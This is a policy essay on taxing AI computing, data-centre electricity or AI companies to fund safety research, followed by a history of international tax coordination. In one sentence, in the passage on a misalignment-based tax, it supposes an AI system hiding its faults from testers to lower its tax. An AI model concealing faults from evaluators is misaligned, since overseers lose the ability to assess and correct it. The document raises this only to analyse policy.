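The bill also covers some uses of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that deploys one would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). This would be hard to enforce, because a company that installs a model and hires fewer people the following year can say that demand was weak, and the government could not disprove that from the company's electricity bill or token count.

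### A tax paid in shares

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would take a share of AI companies instead of charging for their computing. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which includes AI data centres, chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve everyone else's stake. If it later issued more shares, for example to pay its staff, the Treasury would get an equal number.

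Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from their AI business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* casts doubt on whether a company like Amazon could do this cleanly. Such a company would have an incentive to class its activities as non-AI, since those would escape the tax. But as with a wealth tax paid in shares, the government could collect the tax without valuing the company.

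The bill authorises yearly spending of 5 percent of the fund's market value. If the fund held $1 trillion of shares, that would be $50 billion a year, and a $1 billion safety budget would use 2 percent of that amount. But the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and many AI companies pay no dividends. Axios notes that the bill doesn't specify where the cash would come from.

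The bill might still do more for safety than its spending plans suggest, because a commission would vote the government's shares, put representatives on company boards and manage the fund with public safety as one of its goals. The commission could press a company to spend more on safety even if no money went to outside researchers.

### Where the money would go

The table shows the main measures and proposals as of early December 2026.

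| Measure | Base and rate | Expected yearly revenue | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kWh | $600 million, the legal maximum | Education and health care | In force until June 2028 |
| H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kWh | $1.76 billion | Conservation, housing, toxic waste clean-up, highways and energy | Sent to House committees in August 2026 |
| H.R. 10044 | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | No estimate | Public jobs programme | Sent to House committees in August 2026 |
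| Wyden staff proposal | Low single-digit share of data-centre receipts | No estimate | Undecided, with displaced workers a priority | Awaiting a draft bill |
| Sanders bill, S. 4825 | New shares, until the state owns half | 5% of the fund's value | Payments to citizens, health, education and housing | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Australian Academy of Science | 2.5% of revenue | No estimate | National computing and AI research | Proposed to a parliamentary committee |
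| US share of chip sales to China | 25% | Probably little | General budget | In force |

The House bills are far from becoming law. FastDemocracy's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) showed no votes on H.R. 10102 in early September, and any bill this Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the term ends in early January 2027.

None of the seven proposals lists AI safety research as a use for the money. The Australian levy comes closest, because it would fund AI research and the academy also wants developers of high-risk AI agents to prove that their systems are safe. But the academy presents the levy as a way to build Australia's own computing and AI industry. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, H.R. 10044 lists scientific research among the jobs it would create. An administrator who interpreted that broadly might use the money to employ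 some safety researchers. Outside this group, New York plans to charge large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them, which is closer to a regulatory assessment.

A government that relies on these taxes for other things may be reluctant to share the revenue. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, notes that Virginia's tax helps to reduce health insurance premiums for 200,000 people, which could give the state a reason to want more data centres. A legislator who later wanted some of the money for AI safety would have to cut that support or raise the tax rate.

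Giving AI safety a share of the revenue would be much easier before a bill passes. H.R. 10102 divides its revenue equally among five federal funds. If Congress added a sixth for AI safety, that fund would receive about $290 million a year, nearly three times the smallest reference sum. One percent of the revenue would be $17.6 million, more than CAISI's present budget. Wyden's staff asked the public how to spend the revenue from their tax, but the deadline for comments was 31 August.

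### What rate would raise a billion dollars?

The rate needed is the budget divided by the tax base. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Raising $1 billion from that would take

$1 billion / $725 billion = 0.14 percent

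Nvidia sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the three months to late July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Four such quarters would total $356 billion. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, after growth of about 12 percent a year. At that rate, they would use around 500 billion in 2026.

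| Tax base | Yearly size | Rate for $100 million | Rate for $1 billion | Rate for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by four companies | $725 billion | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | $356 billion | 0.028% | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| Data-centre electricity, worldwide | 500 billion kWh | 0.02 cents per kWh | 0.2 cents per kWh | 2 cents per kWh |
| Data-centre electricity, United States | 176 billion kWh | 0.06 cents per kWh | 0.57 cents per kWh | 5.7 cents per kWh |

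All these rates assume that nobody changes what they buy or where they buy it, and that the government collects all the tax it is due. The worldwide electricity rate also assumes that every country takes part, while the first two assume that someone has the legal power to tax all of the spending. The US government couldn't simply tax all of Nvidia's sales, for instance, because the Constitution bans export taxes. The tax bases also overlap, since much of the four companies' investment goes to Nvidia. Both the investment and the electricity include computing unrelated to AI.

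Errors in the tax bases matter little at the lower budgets. If a government taxed the four companies' investment but could reach only a quarter of it, the rate needed to raise $1 billion would rise from 0.14 to 0.55 percent, still about a tenth of Virginia's ordinary sales tax. But if only American data centres paid, raising $10 billion would require a charge of 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than five times Virginia's rate. At that price, the assumption that nobody would move is no longer believable.

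Some of these tax bases are also steadier than others. If the four companies halved their investment next year, a tax on it would raise half as much, and Nvidia's sales would probably fall sharply too. The data centres they had already built would keep using electricity, so an electricity tax would be a safer way to fund salaries, although people who use data centres only to stream films would also pay it.

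## What would a compute charge do to AI development?

A charge that raises $1 billion a year would add a fraction of a percent to the price of computing, while a charge meant to slow AI would have to add far more. Critics and supporters often confuse the two. Many economists object to both because they would tax something businesses use to make other things.

### The case against taxing inputs

Suppose a firm can translate a batch of documents with either $100 of computing and $50 of labour, or $60 of computing and $100 of labour. It picks the first method, which costs $150 instead of $160. A 50 percent charge on computing would raise the costs to $200 and $190, so the firm would switch to the second. The government would collect $30, but the translations would use $10 more of labour and computing in total. A $30 tax on the finished translations would raise as much without changing the firm's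 method, and customers would pay $180 instead of $190.

The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this in 1971. If a government can tax every final good at whatever rate it likes, it should leave producers' choice of inputs alone, even if it needs a lot of money and cares about inequality. The proof assumes that markets are competitive, that producers either make no pure profit or lose all of it in tax, and that production harms nobody outside the market.

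Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this result to AI. They recommend taxing AI services at the final sale and exempting business use as long as people are the main consumers. They would tax computing mainly in a later economy, where autonomous AI systems own much of the capital and use it for their own purposes. Brookings compares taxing compute now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that the tax would discourage the investment that makes AI cheaper for everyone.

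The assumptions don't all fit the AI industry. Chip makers may earn large monopoly profits, and Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing profit above a normal return is efficient, because the investment would happen anyway. This supports taxing those profits, though a charge on each chip would probably capture some of them too.

US tax law already favors investment in equipment. A company can deduct the whole price of a machine in the year it buys it, as Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*. If it borrows the money, it can also deduct the interest. Korinek and Lockwood note that combining generous deductions with deductible interest can push the effective tax rate on such an investment below zero, which amounts to a subsidy. A small compute charge might cancel only part of that subsidy, although removing the subsidy would be simpler.

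Theory also allows exceptions. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that a government should start taxing AI when office workers and other cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. This finding supports a tax to deal with AI's effect on work, but it isn't about safety.

How much the waste matters depends on the rate. If S is yearly spending on computing, t the rate of the charge and e the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one percent, the value lost is roughly

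½ × e × t² × S

Suppose S is $500 billion and e is 2. A charge of 0.2 percent raises about $1 billion and wastes $2 million. A charge of 2 percent raises nearly $10 billion and wastes about $200 million. Because the loss grows with the square of the rate, the Diamond and Mirrlees argument is a serious objection to a high charge but a weak one to a small charge that only funds AI safety.

A stronger objection comes from Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, which argues that computing is not a vice like smoking, since AI leads to medical advances and further inventions. The 0.2 percent charge reduces computing by 0.4 percent, or $2 billion. If each dollar of computing brings 50 cents of benefits to people other than the buyer, they lose $1 billion, as much as the charge raises. But if each dollar does them 50 cents of harm, the same reduction prevents $1 billion of harm.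 The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether computing does other people more good than harm.

### Does computing track the danger?

Korinek and Lockwood leave AI's existential risks out of their analysis, and they accept that taxing activities that harm others can make an economy more efficient. So their work is not an argument against a Pigouvian charge, which is set equal to the harm an activity does to others.

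Nobody knows what that charge should be, because people who know the field well disagree about the risk by a factor of at least 10,000. Jones uses a 1 percent risk of extinction over two decades and a value of $10 million per life. For Americans alone, that implies an expected loss of about $1.7 trillion a year, more than twice the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. If the risk over the same period is one in a million, the loss is $170 million a year, and a charge of about 0.02 percent of the companies' investment would cover it.

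Even if the total were agreed, a government would have to divide it among developers, and computing use is a rough measure of how much danger each one causes. The most capable models have generally needed very large training runs, but the same number of operations could train a model that forecasts the weather or one that writes software for cyberattacks. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour also uses computing, so a flat charge makes safety research more expensive. A developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download pays no more than one that keeps it private.

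A tax could try to measure the danger directly. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests the formula

T = R × M

where T is the tax, R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its degree of misalignment, from 0 for a system that does what humanity wants to 1 for one that completely fails to. A system with $10 billion of revenue and an M of 0.1 would owe $1 billion. This is a much better target than computing, but M would have to come from tests that don't exist, and a system that hid its faults from the testers would get a lower tax bill.

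Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on a proxy can misprice harms that vary with context. They still see a reason to tax early in production when a harm is hard to reverse once a model is widely available, because a tax on later use would come too late. That favours a charge on training over a charge on tokens.

Computing is a much better measure of some harms than of catastrophic risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers taxing operations or data-centre electricity to discourage waste, and a meter measures wasted electricity directly. Inspectors can use the amount of computing to decide which developers to examine for catastrophic risk, but it is too crude a measure for setting a price on that risk.

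### Would dearer computing make developers more careful?

A charge might reduce danger even if it didn't price the danger correctly, provided it changed how developers divided their computing between performance and safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice with several developers competing for a prize. Each buys computing at the same price and decides how to divide it. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each suffers a loss.

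For each developer,

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

safety = A × (safety computing)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance of not causing one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. A one percent increase in the computing devoted to safety raises safety by α percent, and a one percent increase in the computing devoted to performance raises performance by β percent. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. If θ is 2, doubling performance divides safety by four unless the developer does more safety work.

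Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, dearer computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α / β

When θ is below that level, cheaper computing is safer.

For example, suppose two developers have α and β both equal to 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Each starts with four units of computing for performance and four for safety, and each has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that both avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If a price rise makes each developer cut both uses to one unit, safety and performance both halve, because each depends on the square root of the computing used for it. But the lower performance also makes the system easier to secure.

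- If θ is 2, the lower performance multiplies safety by four. Its odds rise to 18 to 1, and the chance of a disaster falls from 19 percent to about 10 percent.
- If θ is 0.5, the lower performance multiplies safety by only 1.4. Its odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, and the chance of a disaster rises to about 25 percent.

Real developers would also change how they split computing between safety and performance. With the same equations and starting odds, and a disaster cost of half the prize, doubling the price of computing roughly halves the amount developers buy if each chooses its best plan given the other's. But the chance of a disaster falls only from 19 to 18 percent when θ is 2, and rises to 21 percent when θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, developers cut safety computing more than performance computing because a weaker system needs less protection, and this cancels most of the reduction in risk. A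 charge of 0.2 percent would have a negligible effect in either direction.

These results are theoretical. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove them, and the model assumes that no developer enters or leaves the race. The size of θ is unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which chatbots became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which suggests that cheap computing could improve safety. But keeping an AI under human control is very different from getting it to refuse harmful requests, and may get harder much faster as AI becomes more capable.

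Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, but discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A government could charge everyone and refund part of the money to those who pass. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models AI suppliers and the firms that buy from them, supports both parts of this approach. In the model, audits and fines raise spending on safety but may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise both safety spending and profits but need public money. But the refunds would leave less money for outside research.

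No one seems to have tested the condition on θ against real developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites Jensen and colleagues but models limits on speed instead of prices. It starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taken from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing on safety reduces that chance to 53.6 percent, while choosing one slower pace for all labs in their joint interest reduces it to 4.1 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that if racing is the main problem, paying for safety research won't solve it.

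### Raising money or slowing AI

Some supporters do want a compute tax to slow AI development. The economist Simon Johnson thinks one is worth considering to slow automation, a view the Cato Institute (2026) quotes and disputes. Gordon and Patel object in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, since a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax.

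With the same symbols as before, yearly revenue is

t × S × (1 + t)^(−e)

The table applies this to $500 billion of computing. In the mild case e is 2. In the strong case it is 5, because users can easily switch to computing in another country.

| Charge | Computing left, mild case | Revenue, mild case | Computing left, strong case | Revenue, strong case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.6% | $1 billion | 99% | $1 billion |
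| 20% | 69% | $69 billion | 40% | $40 billion |
| 100% | 25% | $125 billion | 3% | $16 billion |
| 900% | 1% | $45 billion | 0.001% | $45 million |

The rate that raises $1 billion does almost nothing to slow AI. In the mild case, the rates that slow it a lot raise far more than safety research needs, so Gordon and Patel's conflict is less severe for a small safety budget than for a welfare state. But nobody knows in advance which column applies, and a government that doubled the price of computing could collect $125 billion or $16 billion. Revenue also falls as the charge succeeds in slowing AI, so a safety institute that depended on a share of it would lose income if the government raised the charge further.

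A charge is also an imprecise way to slow AI development. If computing would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, cutting it by three quarters sets developers back by a year. After that, their computing grows as fast as before unless the rate of the charge keeps rising. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing that labs devote to making models more capable lengthens the most dangerous period only from 18 months to 22.1. At the slower common pace, that period would last 69 months, and by Gan's formula labs would have to cut the share to about one eight-hundredth of its original level to achieve this. The model overstates how hard this would be with a tax, because it assumes that labs' total computing keeps growing, while a charge would also discourage them from buying chips. Still, a legal limit on training would slow development much more predictably.

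Slowing AI development could mean losing a lot of economic growth. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that official forecasts put American labour productivity growth at only 1.4 percent a year over the next decade, compared with rates that were often above 3 percent in the 1960s. The paper predicts that AI will close much of that gap. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent will accept much more lost growth to reduce it than people who put it near zero, but neither group has much reason to oppose a 0.2 percent charge.

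### Users, small developers and better algorithms

Developers would probably pass some of the charge on to customers. If computing accounts for half the cost of a $20 subscription, a 0.2 percent charge adds two cents and a 100 percent charge adds $10. Faivre and Cen argue that higher prices can serve a corrective tax's purpose, because customers then use less of the harmful product. But customers whose use may be harmless, such as those who sort their email with AI, would also pay more.

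ITIF worries that smaller firms would suffer most. A university laboratory that rents 100 chips all year at $2.50 an hour spends about $2.2 million. A 0.2 percent charge would cost it about $4,400, which is bearable, while a 100 percent charge would double its bill. The law could exempt the first million chip-hours a year, which would cover all of the laboratory's use but less than half a percent of the 240-million-chip-hour training run from the verification example. Faivre and Cen think a tax may be easier for small firms to comply with than new technical rules, because they already have accountants and file tax returns.

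Exempting small companies could make the AI race more dangerous. In Jensen and colleagues' model, when greater performance makes safety much harder, a discount for the weaker developer tends to be worse than one for the leader, because it narrows the gap between them, which makes them compete harder. So an exemption for academics and small start-ups looks reasonable, but one that helps a close competitor catch up might not be.

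Better algorithms weaken the charge over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in three years, and the charge on it will fall by the same proportion. Total revenue may not fall, because developers have so far tended to spend the savings on larger models.

A high charge would give developers another reason to find methods that need less compute. Such methods would help limit electricity use, but they would also make dangerous projects harder to find for a verification body that looks for large numbers of chips. At 0.2 percent, the charge would add very little to what developers already save by using fewer chips.

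### Would computing move abroad?

ITIF argues that a compute tax would push investment overseas and weaken the United States without slowing AI worldwide. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that attract data centres, but doesn't estimate how many would move at a given tax rate.

Data centres in the United States have responded to state taxes. In 2009, after Washington State decided that sales tax applied to servers in data centres, Microsoft moved its new Azure cloud service out of a data centre in Quincy, Washington, and blamed the tax change. The legislature restored an exemption the next year, and companies resumed building. But that tax was about 8 percent, or 40 times as high as a 0.2 percent charge, and moving between American states is much easier than moving abroad.

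Power prices suggest that companies tolerate small differences in cost. On the figures used earlier for an AI chip, a 0.2 percent charge adds half a cent to an hour's rent, the same as raising the price of electricity by about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity prices already differ between countries by many times that. Ireland has some of the most expensive electricity in Europe, yet data centres use more than a fifth of its supply. Its low corporation tax helps explain this, so companies do consider taxes, but they weigh them against land, grid connections, laws and staff.

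Computing can leave a country very fast if the penalty for staying is high enough. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. Cambridge University researchers estimated that its share of the world's mining fell from nearly half in April to almost nothing in July, while the American share roughly doubled over the summer. By the autumn about a fifth of the world's mining was back in China, apparently in secret. Miners need little besides chips and cheap power, so they can move more easily than an AI company with a $10 billion building. But training a model is more like mining than answering customers' questions is, because it can be done far from any user. A high charge would therefore tend to drive away training, which is the activity safety inspectors most want to watch.

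Developers could avoid a compute charge without moving their offices. A company in California could train a model on rented chips in Abu Dhabi and download it when it was finished. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues favour would still apply when the company sold use of the model, but it wouldn't cover training, which happens before there are any sales to tax. A government could instead make resident companies report the computing they rent abroad and pay the charge on it, much as European businesses already account for VAT on foreign digital services. A company could still avoid the charge by moving abroad itself.

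Relocation would also affect how much a compute charge slows AI development. In Gan's model, when a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. A country that taxed only its own developers would face a similar problem. A charge on the first sale of each chip would be harder to escape, because the buyer would pay it no matter where the chip ended up, but it would need the cooperation of the few states that control the chip supply.

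## How have states coordinated taxes on mobile capital?

Depositors and companies can move bank deposits or reported profits in an afternoon to avoid a tax, whereas moving a data centre is slow and expensive. Governments have tried for decades to coordinate their taxes on deposits and profits, with mixed results, and have only recently begun to discuss doing the same for billionaires' fortunes.

### Why countries undercut each other

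Suppose companies in each of two countries earn $100 billion of profit, and both countries tax it at 20 percent, so each raises $20 billion. If one country cuts its rate to 15 percent, companies shift half of the other country's profit to it. The country with the lower rate now taxes $150 billion and raises $22.5 billion, while the other raises $10 billion. If both cut their rates to 15 percent, the profit goes back to where it was and each raises $15 billion.

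| | B charges 20% | B charges 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 20% | A raises $20 billion, B $20 billion | A raises $10 billion, B $22.5 billion |
| A charges 15% | A raises $22.5 billion, B $10 billion | A raises $15 billion, B $15 billion |

A raises more by charging 15 percent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut their rates, and each raises $5 billion less than if neither had cut. Each then has a reason to cut again, because a country that lowers its rate to 11 percent while its rival stays at 15 would raise $16.5 billion.

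Countries lower their tax rates to attract mobile capital, which economists call tax competition. The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to about 23 percent in the early 2020s. Competition doesn't drive rates to zero, because factories and staff are hard to move. Some economists welcome the pressure because it makes it harder for governments to waste money. This argument supports low taxes in general, but it doesn't help a country that can't enforce the higher rate its voters want.

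Small countries have the most to gain from undercutting other countries' tax rates. A tiny country with $1 billion of its own profit raises $200 million at 20 percent. If it cuts its rate to 1 percent and attracts $50 billion of profit from a large neighbour, it raises $510 million, and the neighbour loses $10 billion in revenue. An agreement to keep both rates at 20 percent would leave the small country worse off, so it has no reason to sign.

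The large country can instead charge its own companies the difference between the small country's 1 percent rate and its own 20 percent. Companies then save nothing by shifting their profit, so they leave it where it is. The small country collects 1 percent of its own $1 billion, or $10 million, and would do better to go back to 20 percent.

### Finding hidden bank accounts

Havens have also competed by offering secrecy. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on harmful tax competition. Two members, Switzerland and Luxembourg, declined to support it. In 2000 the OECD listed 35 tax havens and threatened them with "defensive measures". The campaign depended on American support, and in 2001 the new US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, objected to telling other countries how to set their taxes. The OECD then settled for having havens answer questions about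 suspected tax evaders. Most havens agreed and lost little by doing so, because a tax office had to know whom it suspected before it could ask.

In 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions. A haven could get off the OECD's list by signing 12 agreements to share information on request, and some havens signed agreements with each other to reach 12. Zucman and the economist Niels Johannesen later found that depositors responded mainly by moving money to havens with fewer agreements.

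The European Union had adopted a stronger measure, the Savings Directive, which took effect in 2005. Most member states began reporting to one another the interest their banks paid to each other's residents. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could keep bank customers' names secret if they withheld tax on the interest, at a rate that rose from 15 to 35 percent, and sent three quarters of the revenue to the customers' home countries. Switzerland and several other havens agreed to do the same.

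The directive covered interest paid to individuals, so it did not apply to dividends or to accounts held by shell companies. Johannesen found that EU residents' deposits in Swiss banks fell by 30 to 40 percent around the time the tax began, compared with other foreigners' deposits. Much of the money had probably not returned to the depositors' home countries. Companies registered in places such as Panama began to hold more in Swiss banks around the same time.

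In 2010, the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which imposes a 30 percent withholding tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that do not report their American customers. A Swiss bank that received $100 million a year in interest and dividends on American securities would lose $30 million of it by refusing to report. Few banks earned enough from hiding Americans' money to justify that loss, and no large bank could do without American securities. The governments of most financial centres signed agreements to help their banks comply.

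Once banks had built systems to report Americans' accounts, European governments asked for the same information about their own residents. The OECD published a common standard in 2014, and countries began exchanging bank data automatically in 2017. The standard also requires banks to identify who controls many of the shell companies that hold accounts with them. If a German keeps €2 million in a Singaporean bank through a Panamanian company, the bank has to identify that person and report the account's balance and income each year to Singapore's tax office, which passes them on to Germany.

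Damluji cites an estimate that data exchange has reduced evasion through offshore accounts by two thirds. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, estimated that people held offshore wealth equal to about a tenth of world GDP in both 2007 and 2022, but that the share escaping tax fell from nearly all to about a quarter. These figures depend partly on assumptions about how well banks follow the rules.

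A study by the economists Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found a much smaller effect, a fall of about 12 percent in foreigners' deposits in havens. The results don't necessarily conflict, because an account holder who starts declaring her income can leave her money where it is. The study also found signs that some deposits had moved to the United States, which receives more information from other countries than it sends back.

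Poorer countries often receive no data, because governments usually share it only with countries that collect and protect the same data themselves. Nigeria raised this problem at UN talks in December 2026 and asked for a treaty that would include countries outside the present arrangements. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that governments still lose $169 billion a year to rich people who hide money offshore. The true figure could be quite different, because hidden wealth can only be estimated roughly.

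### A minimum tax on company profits

Bank-data exchange lets each country enforce its own tax but doesn't stop other countries from openly charging less. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a remedy for company profits. Under the agreement, multinational groups with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country where they operate, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains. The first countries applied the rule in January 2024, and more than 65 had begun to implement it by October 2025, according to Reuters' *More than 145 countries agree on amendment to global minimum tax deal* (2026).

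Suppose a French group earns $1 billion in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent. The amount missing is

(15% − 5%) × $1 billion = $100 million

Governments have three chances to collect it, in this order:

1. The haven can collect it with a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the haven doesn't, France can charge the parent company.
3. If France doesn't either, other participating countries where the group operates can collect it under a backstop rule, dividing it according to how many staff and how much equipment the group has in each.

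If Germany has 80 percent of the staff and 60 percent of the equipment in those other countries, it collects the average of the two, 70 percent, which is $70 million. If Japan has the rest, it collects the remaining $30 million.

The group pays $150 million in total in each case, so it gains nothing from the haven's low rate. The haven can collect the $100 million itself or let another government collect it. Madrid faced a similar choice after Spain introduced its national solidarity tax. Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced one of 15 percent for large multinationals.

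The rule leaves some room for tax competition because it exempts part of the profit from real activity. In 2026 a group can exclude profit equal to about 7.4 percent of the value of its buildings and equipment in a country, plus a share of its wages there. If the $1 billion of profit came from a new $10 billion data centre, the group could exclude $740 million before counting wages, and the top-up would fall from $100 million to $26 million or less. So a country can still use low taxes to attract the data centres that a compute charge would cover.

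### The exemption for American companies

The backstop rule could apply to an American group even though the United States had never adopted the minimum tax. If tax credits reduced the group's effective tax rate at home below 15 percent, its French subsidiary might have to pay the difference to France. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump withdrew from the agreement, claiming it gave other countries "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income".

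In May 2025 Congress proposed a retaliatory tax, section 899. According to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, it would have imposed extra US taxes on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including any country with the backstop rule. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American groups, and the Trump administration then encouraged Congress to drop section 899. The 147 countries in the OECD-led talks accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, after the US had pressed the last holdouts.

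In principle, groups from any country with a strict enough tax system can use the exemption. Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* lists the conditions, which include a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 percent. As of January 2026, only the United States had qualified.

American groups still owe a haven's domestic top-up tax. If the group in the example were American, it would pay the missing $100 million to a haven with such a tax. If the haven didn't have one, France, Germany and Japan couldn't collect the money. The United States might collect some of it under its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but that tax pools profits from many countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in the haven.

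The OECD expected the original minimum tax to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year. In *A blank cheque?* (2025), the British campaign group TaxWatch gives a "ball-park estimate" that the exemption would free American multinationals from about $40.5 billion of top-up taxes a year, including about $6 billion for the large technology companies. The $40.5 billion would be a fifth to a little over a quarter of the revenue the OECD expected, though the two estimates use different methods. The loss should shrink as more low-tax countries introduce domestic top-up taxes, which American companies can't avoid.

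Critics expect the exemption to weaken the rest of the system. Funcas' *Global Minimum Tax in Flux* (2025) warns that a minimum tax that doesn't bind the world's largest economy could become a "patchwork". ZEW, a German economic research institute, argued in a policy brief that the EU should suspend the tax because it puts European firms at a disadvantage. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* says some groups might move their parent company to the United States. The January agreement also gave governments more freedom to offer tax incentives tied to real activity. Bruegel's *How global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe’s tax incentives* examines this change country by country for the EU.

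But the minimum tax is still operating. In September 2026 the participating countries published new guidance and a procedure for reviewing each other's laws, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026). Zorka Milin, who leads an American coalition for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that the January deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax". That seems about right, although the deal weakened the tax most for the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have their headquarters.

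### The tax on financial transactions

The economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency exchanges in 1972 to discourage short-term speculation. At a rate of 1 percent per exchange, an investor who buys a foreign bond and sells it a week later pays 2 percent in tax, which could easily be more than she earned. If she holds the bond for ten years, the same tax comes to only 0.2 percent a year. Tobin cared little about the revenue. Campaigners later became interested in the revenue because the currency market is so large that even a tiny rate might fund a great deal of foreign aid.

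Tobin knew that trading could move to any financial centre that did not adopt the tax. This happened to Sweden after it introduced a tax on share trades in 1984 and doubled it in 1986. By 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London, and Sweden abolished the tax the following year.

Britain, by contrast, has long charged a 0.5 percent duty on purchases of shares in British companies, which raises several billion pounds a year. The duty applies wherever the buyer lives, and a buyer who hasn't paid it may be unable to register as the legal owner. That makes it harder to avoid than Sweden's tax, which applied to trades through Swedish brokers and which investors could easily escape by using a broker elsewhere.

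In 2011 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide tax of 0.1 percent on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01 percent on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. It expected the tax to raise €57 billion a year. To prevent relocation, the tax would have applied to a trade if either party was based in a participating country. But EU tax laws need every member state's consent, and Britain, with Europe's largest financial centre, refused.

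Eleven EU countries decided in 2013 to go ahead with a financial transaction tax without the other members, but they disagreed about whether to include derivatives and pension funds and who would get the revenue. Estonia left the group, and by 2019 the remaining ten were discussing taxing only trades in large companies' shares. This might have raised about €3.5 billion, but they couldn't agree on it either. France, Italy and Spain each introduced their own tax on trades in their large companies' shares, similar to Britain's.

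### Taxing digital companies where their customers are

The countries that agreed on the minimum tax in 2021 also agreed to change which countries can tax some company profits. Under old tax treaties, a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or other physical presence there, so a search engine can earn a lot from a country's advertisers and owe that country almost no tax. The plan would have given customers' countries the right to tax a quarter of the profits that the largest companies earn above 10 percent of revenue.

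For example, a company with $100 billion of revenue and $30 billion of profit has $20 billion of profit above that level. The plan would reallocate a quarter of it, or $5 billion. A country with 4 percent of the company's sales could then tax $200 million, even if the company had no office there.

Unlike the minimum tax, this needed a new treaty, because existing treaties forbade what it required. The treaty couldn't take effect without the United States, because so many of the companies were American, and two thirds of the US Senate would have had to approve it. The negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. On 30 October 2026 the OECD said that member countries had asked it for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy (Pinner, 2026, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

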